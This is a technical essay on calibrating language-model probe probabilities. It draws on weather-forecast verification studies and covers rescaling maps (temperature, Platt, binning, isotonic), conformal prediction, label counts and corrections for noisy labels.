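*Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes meteorology as the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that people have evaluated in detail. Two later studies show what such evaluations can find.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, over 14 months from November 2004. The forecasts covered daytime hours, from the same day to nine days ahead. Bickel and Kim chose one city in each of the 50 states, dropped eight that were too far from a weather station or at too different an altitude, and compared the forecasts for the other 42 with hourly rain records.

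*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) repeated the exercise with almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations over two years from November 2008. This time it compared forecasts from the National Weather Service up to three days ahead, The Weather Channel up to nine, and a company called CustomWeather up to fourteen.

Both studies report a skill score, the proportion by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of always forecasting the base rate:

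skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the base rate) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasting the base rate has a skill of 0, and a skill below 0 is worse than the base rate. The table gives the scores for October to March.

| Days ahead | Weather Channel, 2004–06 | Weather Channel, 2008–10 | National Weather Service, 2008–10 | CustomWeather, 2008–10 |
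|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.369 | 0.409 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.345 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.117 | – | 0.154 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.056 | – | −0.099 |
| 8 | −0.053 | −0.041 | – | −0.124 |
| 9 | −0.098 | −0.080 | – | −0.171 |

CustomWeather's forecasts cover 24 hours and the others 12, so small differences between its column and the rest mean little.

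Skill falls as forecasts look further ahead, mainly because resolution falls. It is harder to tell wet days from dry ones a week ahead. Calibration need not get worse. Bickel and Kim point out that an event with a forecast probability of 0.3 should happen 30% of the time whether the forecast is for the next hour or the next year. A forecaster who knows little about next week can stay calibrated by keeping close to the base rate. Within the range where the forecasts were reasonably good, Bickel and colleagues found that resolution fell while the reliability term hardly changed.

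For the National Weather Service's forecasts, resolution was about ten times the penalty for miscalibration. Most of the probabilities failed a strict statistical test of calibration, but with about 250,000 forecasts for each season and number of days ahead, even a small discrepancy is enough to fail. Some of the discrepancies came from rounding, and adding 0.05 would have improved the one-day probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8.

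Other errors were larger. In 2004–06, when The Weather Channel gave a 0.2 chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. These forecasts made up 28% of all same-day forecasts and added about 0.006 to the reliability term of the Brier score; the full score was 0.095. Across all same-day forecasts, the average probability was 0.232, while it rained 18.0% of the time. From April to September, the average probability was 8.6 percentage points too high.

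Bickel and Kim tentatively trace this bias towards rain to the forecasters' software. Forecasters changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of entering a probability, and the software changed the underlying numbers as little as possible to match the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all low values as nearly the same.

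The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting 0.5 because it expected its audience to read that number as an admission of ignorance, according to Bickel and colleagues. Of 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 were 0.6 and only 95 were 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is a strong statement in places where it rains on about a fifth of days. The gap at 0.5 is visible in the forecasts alone, but measuring the forecasts' error required rain records. At nine days ahead, the frequency of rain was between 12% and 32% for every stated probability, so forecasts of 0.6 were too high.

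Both errors came from procedures that the company could change, and anyone with the records could correct for them. Bickel and colleagues calculate that recalibration would give every provider positive skill at every distance, even where the table shows a negative score. The corrected long-range forecasts would be much less sharp, because the originals contained little information.

### Seidenfeld's objection

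The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration by itself is a poor goal, partly because it can reward a forecaster for hiding what she knows. Suppose she has said 0.5 on ten days and it rained on six of them. She now believes the chance of rain tomorrow is only 0.05. If she says 0.5 again and it stays dry, it will have rained on 6 of the 11 days, or about 55%. That is closer to 50% than before, so she has improved her calibration by giving a forecast she did not believe.

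Seidenfeld also argued that long-run calibration is "otiose" as a test of which forecaster's opinions are better. Dawid had proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian, whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them accordingly, expects to be well calibrated. Two such forecasters may therefore disagree about almost everything and still each expect to be calibrated. A probe's self-expected Brier score has a similar weakness, since it assumes the probe's own probabilities are correct.

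The usual reply to the complaint that forecasters can hide what they know is to judge forecasts by a proper score. When the chance of rain is 0.05, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 and a forecast of 0.05 has an expected penalty of 0.0475, so the forecaster scores better by being honest. Proper scores also reward resolution, which was the source of the National Weather Service's skill.

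This reply is sound, but proper scores and resolution also require labels. If Seidenfeld is right, we need outcomes for more than checking calibration.

### What made it work for rain

Rain forecasters had a clearly defined event to predict and many similar cases, and they learned within a day whether it had rained. Probes meet these conditions on some questions, but rarely on the questions where people most want to use them.

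The forecast event was at least 0.01 inch of water in a particular gauge during a particular period, but many people misunderstood it. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, questioned 79 people in Eugene, Oregon. Only 39% knew that the forecast referred to rain at a point, and 56% thought that it meant rain somewhere in the area. More of them understood the probability itself, with 65% and 90% correctly answering two questions about it. The difference between a point and an area matters for calibration because a probability that is right for one gauge will usually be too low for rain somewhere in a whole city.

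A probe's output is open to the same confusion. A score of 0.7 may be calibrated as the chance that a statement is true and badly calibrated as the chance that experts would accept it. For "The city of Paris is in France" the event is clear enough. For "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" nobody has specified what observation would settle the matter. The belief target has no equivalent of the rain gauge at all. (Even in meteorology some events lack one, and forecasters of tornadoes and aircraft icing have to rely on much less dependable reports.)

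Large numbers matter because chance alone can move an observed frequency a long way. Both rain studies count a probability f as calibrated if the observed frequency lies within

f ± 2.576 √(f(1 − f) / N)

where N is the number of times that forecasters issued it. A calibrated forecast will fall outside this range only 1% of the time. For a score of 0.7 that a probe gives to 40 statements, the range runs from 0.51 to 0.89, so the test would miss serious overconfidence. With 4,000 statements it narrows to between 0.68 and 0.72.

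Researchers can easily produce 4,000 statements from a template, but the formula assumes that the cases are independent. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that rain forecasts are not fully independent and that allowing for this would widen the range. Seidenfeld warned that calibration curves are useless if one ignores how the questions are connected. The problem is likely to be worse for templated statements, because a probe can get them all wrong together. For example, the early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues tested misclassified nearly all of the negated sentences about cities. Four thousand such sentences may provide little more evidence about calibration than a handful of unrelated ones.

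The cases must also resemble the question of interest. A forecast for Denver tomorrow can be grouped with other forecasts for Denver, or at least for similar climates. It is much less clear which statements to group with "humans have free will", and a different grouping could give a different frequency.

Speed is the easiest condition to meet for known facts because their answers are available at once. Probes on forecasting questions can be checked once the questions resolve. But unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot have seen tomorrow's weather, a language model may have read the answer to a factual question many times during training.

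Quick answers are also valuable because a calibration can go out of date. From April to September, The Weather Channel's one-day forecasts were on average 6.4 percentage points too high in the earlier study but only 0.6 points too high in the later one. Subtracting 6.4 points from the later forecasts would have made them almost six points too low on average. Some of the change may reflect the different places in the two studies, but the example shows that even a calibration based on outcomes relies on the assumption that new cases will behave like the old ones.

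A probe's calibration may drift whenever its questions change, or when developers retrain the language model and so alter its activations. Weather forecasters can keep checking for such drift because new rain readings arrive every day. On questions that nobody can answer, a probe's calibration could drift without anyone finding out.

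## The view that questions with known answers are enough

Many researchers accept that calibration needs outcomes, and they take them from questions with known answers. A geographical database can supply thousands of labelled sentences about cities, and an archive of resolved forecasting questions can supply labelled predictions. The method is well developed and often works for new questions of the same kind as the labelled ones. This does not show that the calibration carries over to unanswerable questions.

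### The standard procedure

A researcher divides the labelled statements at random into three parts and then

1. trains the probe on one part;
2. runs the probe on another part and fits a rescaling map to the scores and labels;
3. measures the calibration of the rescaled probabilities on the remaining part;
4. applies the probe and the map, both now fixed, to new statements.

The map needs its own statements because a probe does better on its training statements than on new ones. A linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, so it can usually separate a few hundred training statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. If it does, a map fitted to those statements would push every score towards 0 or 1, because the probe made no mistakes on them.

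*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* follows this procedure. Its probe reads a model's activations before the model answers and predicts how often it will answer correctly. The researchers fitted a map on held-out questions to rescale these predictions, then used the rescaled values as targets for steering the model's stated confidence. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE of Mistral-7B's stated confidence from 0.351 to 0.033. These figures measure the calibration of the steered confidence, not of the probe, but a badly calibrated probe would have supplied the wrong targets.

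### Four rescaling maps

The maps usually start from the raw score s, the total that a linear probe computes before applying the sigmoid. If the probe's output is p, then s = ln(p / (1 − p)). The overconfident probe from the earlier example, which assigns 0.9 to 50 statements and 0.1 to another 50, has raw scores of 2.2 and −2.2.

**Temperature scaling** divides the raw score by a constant T:

q = σ(s / T)

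A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. The researcher chooses the T that gives the lowest average logarithmic score on the held-out statements. In the example, where 35 of the upper 50 statements and 15 of the lower 50 are true, T is about 2.6. This turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3, which match the fractions of true statements in the two groups.

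**Platt scaling**, named after the computer scientist John Platt, adds a shift:

q = σ(a·s + c)

The researcher fits a and c by logistic regression, with s as the only input. The shift, c, matters when a probe's errors are mostly in one direction. Suppose 0.9 should be 0.7, but 0.1 is already right because only 5 of the lower 50 statements are true. Temperature scaling has to adjust both scores symmetrically around 0.5, so it gives 0.8 and 0.2, which are both wrong. Platt scaling, with a = 0.69 and c = −0.68, gives 0.7 and 0.1.

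**Histogram binning** sorts the held-out statements into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of true statements there, without assuming a particular curve. If 12 of the 20 held-out statements between 0.8 and 0.9 are true, every new score in that range becomes 0.6.

**Isotonic regression**, which Dimitriadis and colleagues used to set bins from the data, also works as a rescaling map. It starts with each held-out label as its own estimate and averages neighbouring groups wherever the estimate would otherwise fall as the score rises. Take six statements:

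| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic estimate | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The labels fall from 1 to 0 between the scores 0.4 and 0.5, so those two statements share an estimate of 1/2. The next label, 0, is lower than 1/2, so its statement joins them and the shared estimate drops to 1/3.

### What happens to the ranking

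Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, and neither does Platt scaling if a is positive, because a statement with a higher s also has a higher a·s + c, and the sigmoid preserves that order. AUROC therefore stays the same. Statements with equal scores still have equal scores after scaling, so the resolution is unchanged too, and any improvement in the Brier score comes from reliability.

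With few labels or a weak probe, the best-fitting *a* may be negative. The map then reverses the ranking and turns an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55, so researchers often require *a* to be positive.

Isotonic regression can change AUROC because merging scores creates ties. In the six-statement example, the true statement at 0.4 ranks below two false ones before merging and ties with them afterwards, which raises AUROC from 7/9 to 8/9. This gain is inflated because it is measured on the same labels that determined the merging. If statements scored at 0.7 are in fact true more often than those at 0.4, merging them loses a useful distinction. Histogram binning also creates ties and can reverse the order of neighbouring bins.

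### Repairing a misplaced cut-off

Sometimes adding a single constant to the score, σ(s + c), gives most of the improvement. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, this shift raised a small model's accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The model had answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises, because its internal score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no". But the margin between the two scores was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887.

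The researchers subtracted a constant of about 2.93 from the margin. They fitted the constant on 29 logical structures, tested it on a thirtieth, and repeated this until they had tested all thirty. Platt scaling did no better, which makes sense because accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off an answer falls, and changing the slope alters only how confident the answer is.

Half of the conclusions were valid, so the researchers could also make this repair by putting the cut-off at the median margin, which again gave 81.0%. A known base rate can therefore replace individual labels for placing the cut-off, if the margins already rank the statements well. It cannot show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The experiment corrected the model's own output rather than a probe's, but a probe with a misplaced bias term would need the same correction.

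### Results on familiar kinds of question

A probe may not need a calibration map. Sarfati and colleagues trained their forecasting probes with the logarithmic score, kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out questions, and used its sigmoid outputs without adjusting them. The table compares these outputs with the models' stated confidence on new questions from the same collection.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
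|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Unlike the two GLM models, Eternis-Forecaster was trained specifically for forecasting. The probes were better calibrated for all three models. Their advantage in ranking is less certain for GLM-4.7-Flash, because its written reasoning often contained a draft answer that the probe could detect. Among the 423 forecasts without a draft answer, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111.

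The probe's design also affected calibration. On Eternis-Forecaster, Sarfati and colleagues tried three ways of combining the activations of many tokens. Probes that learned how much weight to give each token ranked forecasts about as well as the chosen design, but they were persistently overconfident and would have needed a map from their outputs to calibrated probabilities. The researchers appear to have chosen the design partly from results on the test questions, so 0.044 may be slightly optimistic. For the GLM models, they used separate questions to choose the design.

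These comparisons also favour the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled forecasts, while the stated confidence was left uncorrected. On Eternis-Forecaster the two rank forecasts equally well, so fitting a rescaling to the stated confidence might remove much of the difference in ECE. In one of Sarfati and colleagues' mathematics experiments, rescaled stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe. When a model's stated confidence ranks its answers well, rescaling it may be simpler than training a probe.

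*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that much of the apparent advantage of probes over direct questions comes from better calibration. It compared the two methods on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small models by current standards. On GPT-J, probing was right on 88.6% of a set of science questions and direct questioning on 84.1%. On a set of everyday factual claims, the figures were 71.0% and 50.4%. On most of the datasets, it was rare for the probe to be confidently right while the model was confidently wrong. More often, one of the two was unsure, and the probe's probabilities matched its accuracy better than the model's did.

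Here too, the probes were trained on many labelled examples, while the models were given none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled answers, it outperformed the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and did worse by 1.7 points on the third. Part of the probes' advantage therefore came from the labels rather than from access to the activations.

Researchers can also rescale a probe to match something other than the truth, because rescaling fits the probe to whatever answers they have recorded. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how happy, sad or frightening a language model would rate a story, on a scale from 0 to 10. The predictions had a systematic bias, which isotonic regression largely removed. The "known answers" here were the model's own ratings, so the corrected probes matched what the model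 would report.

### Conformal prediction and statements that are neither true nor false

Held-out labels can be used for conformal prediction, which gives a more modest output than a probability. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use it in sAwMIL, a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" class consists of sentences about invented places, words and drugs, which a model cannot have learned about.

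sAwMIL combines three linear probes. One separates true statements from all others, one does the same for false statements, and one for statements that are neither. They use the activations of every token instead of only the last, and training selects the tokens that carry the strongest signal. A fitted scale and offset turn each probe's output into a number z, and the softmax function turns the three numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

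p(true) = exp(z_true) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)]

and similarly for the other two. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these probabilities are not calibrated. They therefore run the probe on a held-out calibration set and compute a nonconformity score for each statement, which is high when the probe gives little support to the correct label:

nonconformity = [1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of any other label)] / 2

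The method sets the threshold so that 90% of the calibration statements score at or below it. For a new statement, it calculates the nonconformity of each possible label and keeps the labels at or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the probe gives a statement 0.80 for true, 0.15 for false and 0.05 for neither. The nonconformity scores are 0.175, 0.825 and 0.875, so only "true" remains and the probe answers "true". With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the scores are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.7. No label remains, so the probe abstains. It also abstains if more than one label remains.

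The guarantee follows from counting. With 99 calibration statements, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new statement comes from the same source as the others, its score for the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is therefore a 90% chance that the score is among the lowest 90 and the set includes the correct label. The argument works for any probe, although a bad one will abstain more often. It assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration statements and the new statement is equally likely. New statements that are harder or on an unfamiliar topic violate this assumption.

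The 90% is an average. If half of the statements are about geography and half about medicine, the sets might contain the right label 99% of the time for geography and 81% for medicine. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also say the method ensures that a statement in the prediction region is classified correctly 90% of the time, which is more than it guarantees. Suppose the probe abstains on 40 of 100 statements because their sets contain both "true" and "false". Those 40 sets include the right label, so all ten misses that a 90% rate allows can fall among the other 60. The probe would then be right on only 50 of the 60 statements it answers, or 83%.

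sAwMIL did well on familiar material. On word definitions, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it correctly classified 86% of true statements, 86% of false ones and 98% of those that were neither, and it abstained on 1% to 8% of each class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added conformal ranges to a simpler probe that separates only true from false. They expected statements about invented words to fall outside both ranges, but only 7% did. The probe classified the other 93% as true or false, so conformal ranges can't replace examples of the statements that a probe should reject.

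### How many labels calibration needs

The range for testing the rain forecasts came from the standard error of a frequency f, √(f(1 − f) / n), where n is the number of independent cases. With 25 labels in a bin where 90% of statements are true, the standard error is 0.06. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.12, so 25 labels are too few to distinguish a frequency of 0.9 from one of 0.8. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so a margin of 0.03 requires about 384, and frequencies nearer 0.5 require even more.

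| Labels in the bin | Standard error at 0.9 | 95% margin at 0.9 | 95% margin at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 384 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1,067 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A researcher would need about 7,000 labels to get a margin of error of 0.03 in each of ten equal-width bins. Collecting that many is feasible for questions about which country a city is in, but rarely for questions that only a specialist can answer.

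Maps with one or two parameters are preferable when labels are few, because every fitted number picks up some chance error. Suppose a researcher has 100 labels, ten in each of ten bins. Histogram binning estimates each bin's frequency from only ten labels, and the errors in these estimates raise the expected Brier score by up to 0.025. Platt scaling raises it by at most about 0.005, because it uses all 100 labels to fit just two numbers. If the probe was already calibrated, either map makes it slightly worse, and histogram binning does so by more.

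Isotonic regression is especially weak at the ends of the scale. In the six-statement example, it maps scores of 0.8 and 0.9 to a probability of 1 based on two labels. One false statement with a score that high would then make the logarithmic score infinite.

A simple map can only correct errors of a simple shape. If a probe is overconfident between 0.6 and 0.7 but accurate elsewhere, Platt scaling cannot correct that range without also changing the others. Flexible maps are therefore safer when there are thousands of labels.

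In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simple calibration map for a small set of labels. They trained an estimator on a model's activations and statistics such as answer length to predict whether the answer was wrong. They compared it with existing uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Most of these measures are not probabilities, so the researchers applied Platt scaling with a positive slope to each one. They fitted its two parameters on 118, 103 and 123 examples in three settings and tested the results on 1,024 questions in each.

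On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, the new estimator had a Brier score of 0.153 against 0.168 for semantic entropy with one model, and 0.117 against 0.158 with another. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the scores were 0.1942 and 0.1946. This difference means little because fitting two parameters on 123 labels can introduce a much larger error, up to about 0.004. Shi and colleagues did not try a more flexible map, so their study illustrates the choice of a two-parameter map but does not test it. The small number of labels supports that choice, since ten bins would have held about 12 labels each.

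Scarce labels also make it hard to check the result, because chance gaps between the scores and the observed frequencies inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated probe's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its ECE over ten bins averages about 0.10 with 100 test labels and 0.03 with 1,000. An ECE of 0.08 from 100 labels is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

Repeated answers to the same question provide less evidence about calibration than answers to new questions. Sarfati and colleagues tested Eternis-Forecaster on 3,020 forecasts, made up of ten attempts at each of 302 questions. With evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.02 if all the forecasts were independent, and about 0.06 if the ten attempts at a question always had the same score and outcome. The probe's ECE of 0.044 is between these values, so chance may account for much of it.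 Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, which is above both.

A small set of labels can still reveal a large error. Suppose a specialist checks 50 statements drawn at random from those that the overconfident probe scores at 0.9 or 0.1, and finds that the score is on the correct side of 0.5 for 35 of them. A calibrated probe would be expected to get 45 right. The observed 70% has a 95% margin of error of 13 percentage points, which is narrow enough to show overconfidence but too wide to determine the size of the correction. The data are compatible with any T from about 1.4 to 7.5, and with a calibrated score of anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83 for the statements that the probe scored at 0.9.

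## The view that wrong or disputed labels can be corrected for

The rescaling methods above treat every label as correct. But labels often come from human annotators, who make mistakes and sometimes disagree for good reasons. Statistical methods can correct for both, but in opposite directions, so a researcher has to know which is happening. The probe should be more confident than the labels suggest when a statement has one right answer and annotators occasionally record the wrong one, but less confident than the majority's label suggests when there is no single right answer.

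### What random errors do to a calibrated probe

Rain gauges are dependable, but records of tornadoes and aircraft icing can be incomplete. A tornado that crosses empty farmland at night may have no witnesses, and forecasters learn about icing largely from pilots who happen to fly through it. Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher found in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks* that forecast probabilities for US tornadoes were consistently too low. If the records they used missed some tornadoes and included few false reports, the real bias was even larger.

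The simplest case for a probe is an annotator who records the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the statement. If a fraction f of a group of statements is true, the fraction labelled true is

(1 − e)f + e(1 − f) = e + (1 − 2e)f

Errors of this kind pull every observed frequency towards 50%. With e = 0.1, a true frequency of 95% is observed as 86%, and 5% as 14%, so a perfectly calibrated probe looks overconfident. A rescaling map fitted to these labels would lower the probe's correct 95% to 86%. More labels of the same quality don't help, because the observed frequency settles at 86%.

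Label errors also distort proper scores. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that these scores favour good forecasts of the observation rather than of the truth. For example, if 95% of a group of statements are true, a probe that returns 0.95 for each has a Brier score of 0.048 against correct labels, and one that returns 0.86 has a worse score, 0.056. Against labels with 10% errors, the first gets 0.129 and the second gets 0.120, so the worse probe gets the better score. Ferro also points out that changes in the quality of the observations affect scores and can mask real changes in a forecaster's performance. A probe could likewise seem to improve because a more careful team had taken over the labelling.

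### A score that allows for the errors

Ferro's remedy is to change the score so that, on average over the recording errors, it equals the score the forecast would have received against the truth. Let s(p, y) be an ordinary score, such as the Brier penalty, and let s* be the corrected score that we want. When the truth is y, the annotator records y with probability 1 − e and the opposite with probability e, so s* must satisfy

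(1 − e) s*(p, y) + e s*(p, 1 − y) = s(p, y)

This has to hold for y = 1 and for y = 0, which gives two equations with two unknowns. Their solution is

s*(p, y) = [(1 − e) s(p, y) − e s(p, 1 − y)] / (1 − 2e)

Substituting the solution into the condition cancels the terms in s(p, 1 − y) and leaves s(p, y) with the coefficient [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e). This equals 1, so the condition holds.

For a probe output of 0.9 and e = 0.1, the corrected Brier penalty is −0.09 if the label is "true" and 0.91 if it is "false". The negative penalty is not a problem because only the average matters. In the running example, 35 of the 50 statements that the probe scores at 0.9 are true, and annotators with a 10% error rate would label about 33 of them true. With the annotators' labels, the ordinary Brier score for these statements would be 0.282. The corrected score would be 0.66 × (−0.09) + 0.34 × 0.91 =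 0.25, the same as the ordinary score with correct labels.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, apply the same principle to the labels themselves, so that it also works for the ECE and for fitting rescaling maps. If annotators label a false statement "true" with probability a and a true statement "true" with probability b, the corrected label is

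(label − a) / (b − a)

With symmetric errors of 10%, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125. In a group with 86% "true" labels, the corrected labels average 0.95, which is the share of statements that are actually true.

Softening the labels by counting each "true" as only 0.9 true would lower the average from 0.86 to 0.79, further from the right answer. Candille and Talagrand (2008), in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*, similarly replaced each weather observation with a probability distribution and found that this made measured reliability worse.

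The correction removes the bias but amplifies chance variation, because it divides by 1 − 2e. Estimating a frequency of 0.9 to within 0.03 takes 384 labels if they are all correct, about 980 if 10% are wrong, and about 6,000 if 30% are wrong. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) proposes a less variable alternative, which averages the score over the possible true values given the recorded one. This requires knowing how likely each true value was before the observation. For a group of statements with the same probe score, that probability is the share of statements that are true, which is what a calibration check is meant to estimate.

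### Estimating the error rate

All of these corrections require knowing the error rate. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* calls knowing this rate crucial to a similar correction for rewarding forecasters. If the real rate is 10% and a researcher assumes 5%, the correction turns the observed 86% into 90% instead of 95%. The data can rule out some assumed rates. For that group, any rate above 14% would turn 86% into a frequency above 100%.

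One way to estimate the rate is to give annotators some items with known answers. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator checked image labels, including 30 controls whose correct labels the researchers knew. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The errors all went in one direction, so the symmetric formula would not have suited them. If such an annotator reports that 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong, the corrected share is 0.10 / 0.71, or 14%. However, the 29% comes from about four mistakes on fourteen images. The annotator's real rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 55%, and the corrected share anywhere from 11% to 22%.

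Annotators' error rates can be estimated from how often they agree, without any known answers. If two annotators each mislabel 10% of statements, independently and equally often for true and false statements, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. We can therefore work backwards from 82% agreement to the 10% error rate. Hanada and Futami use more general versions of this reasoning, which allow error rates to differ between annotators and between true and false statements. Three annotators are then enough, or two if the probe's scores divide the statements into groups with different shares of true statements.

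They tested the method on four datasets about incomes, credit defaults, mortgages and medical spending. They simulated annotators who made random errors, recalibrated several classifiers on the resulting labels, and measured the classifiers' expected calibration error against the original labels.

| Dataset | ECE before | Platt scaling, raw labels | Platt scaling, corrected labels | Histogram binning, raw labels | Histogram binning, corrected labels |
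|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.123 | 0.024 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.140 | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, recalibrating on the raw labels was worse than leaving the classifier alone. Correction helped in all eight, although corrected temperature scaling, which the table omits, made the ECE slightly worse on MEPS. These conditions favoured the method because the simulated errors fit its assumptions. Hanada and Futami also used real human labels on photographs of animals and vehicles, where the errors might not fit them. Recalibrating on the raw labels lowered the ECE measured against the annotators' average answer from 0.028 to 0.005 but raised the ECE measured against the reference labels. Correction raised the first ECE and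 lowered the second.

The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If two annotators make the same mistakes on 10% of statements because they share misconceptions, they always agree, and the method estimates an error rate of zero.

In a project that asked people whether scientific findings would replicate, *Replication Markets* (2020) used the participants' own predictions to estimate error rates. It acknowledged that, without the true outcomes, it could not claim much about whether it had identified the best experts.

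*LWCal* (2026) takes another approach, giving less weight to labels that contradict the classifier when fitting a rescaling map. This makes sense if most contradictions are labelling errors, but it can also discount correct labels that show the probe is overconfident. In the running example, annotators with a 10% error rate label 33 of the upper 50 statements true and 17 false. Halving the weight of the 17 gives an estimated frequency of true statements of 0.80, whereas the real frequency is 0.70. One version of the method has a cautious fallback for cases with many contradictions, which should limit this error.

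### When the probe shares the annotators' mistakes

The correction requires an accurate error rate. It also assumes that, among true statements and among false ones separately, labeling errors are equally common at every probe score. This assumption fails if the probe has learned what annotators tend to think.

Suppose a probe scores 100 statements at 0.8 and their negations at 0.2. Annotators label 80 of the first group true, but ten of those are popular misconceptions, such as "Bats are blind". Only 70 of the 100 are true. In the second group, the annotators wrongly label the negations of those ten misconceptions false, such as "Bats are not blind". Their error rate is 10% among both the true statements and the false ones, so a check against known answers would give e = 0.1.

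The probe should output 0.7 for the first group. Judged by the raw labels, 0.8 looks right, because the probe has learned the misconceptions along with the facts. The correction gives (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.875, which is even further from 0.7, because it treats the annotators' mistakes as random noise that hid some of the probe's successes, but they actually hid some of its failures.

A researcher could avoid this by measuring the error rates separately at each score. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a corrected ECE needs only the average amount of label noise in each bin, which is much easier to estimate than the errors in individual labels. But measuring that average reliably requires correct answers for a sample of statements in each bin, and a researcher who has those answers can calibrate the probe on them directly.

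People's mistakes are often predictable enough for a probe to learn. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that human label errors are correlated with the text being labelled, and that robustness to random errors does not extend to them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared predictable and random errors directly, using linear probes on activations from a model in the GPT-4 family. The researchers trained weak probes on only some of the numbers in each activation vector, then used their answers to science questions as labels for full probes, which had access to all of the numbers. A full probe can reproduce a weak probe's mistakes exactly, and the full probes learned these predictable mistakes, ending up little more accurate than the weak probes that had labelled their data. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped enough at random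 to match the weak probes' error rate. Probes trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves, because the random errors largely averaged out.

In a more extreme test, the researchers added the weak model's opinion to every prompt, which made it trivial to copy, and then fine-tuned whole models. On average, the strong model recovered only 0.2% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% without the added opinion.

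Weather forecasters have met a similar problem when checking forecasts against an "analysis", as they sometimes do. An analysis is an estimate of the atmosphere's state that combines observations with an earlier forecast. A presentation at a workshop of the European weather centre ECMWF (2007) reported that wind forecasts had smaller errors against the analysis than against observations, even after a correction for observation error. It suggested that the assumed observation error was too low or that the analysis had errors correlated with those of the forecasts.

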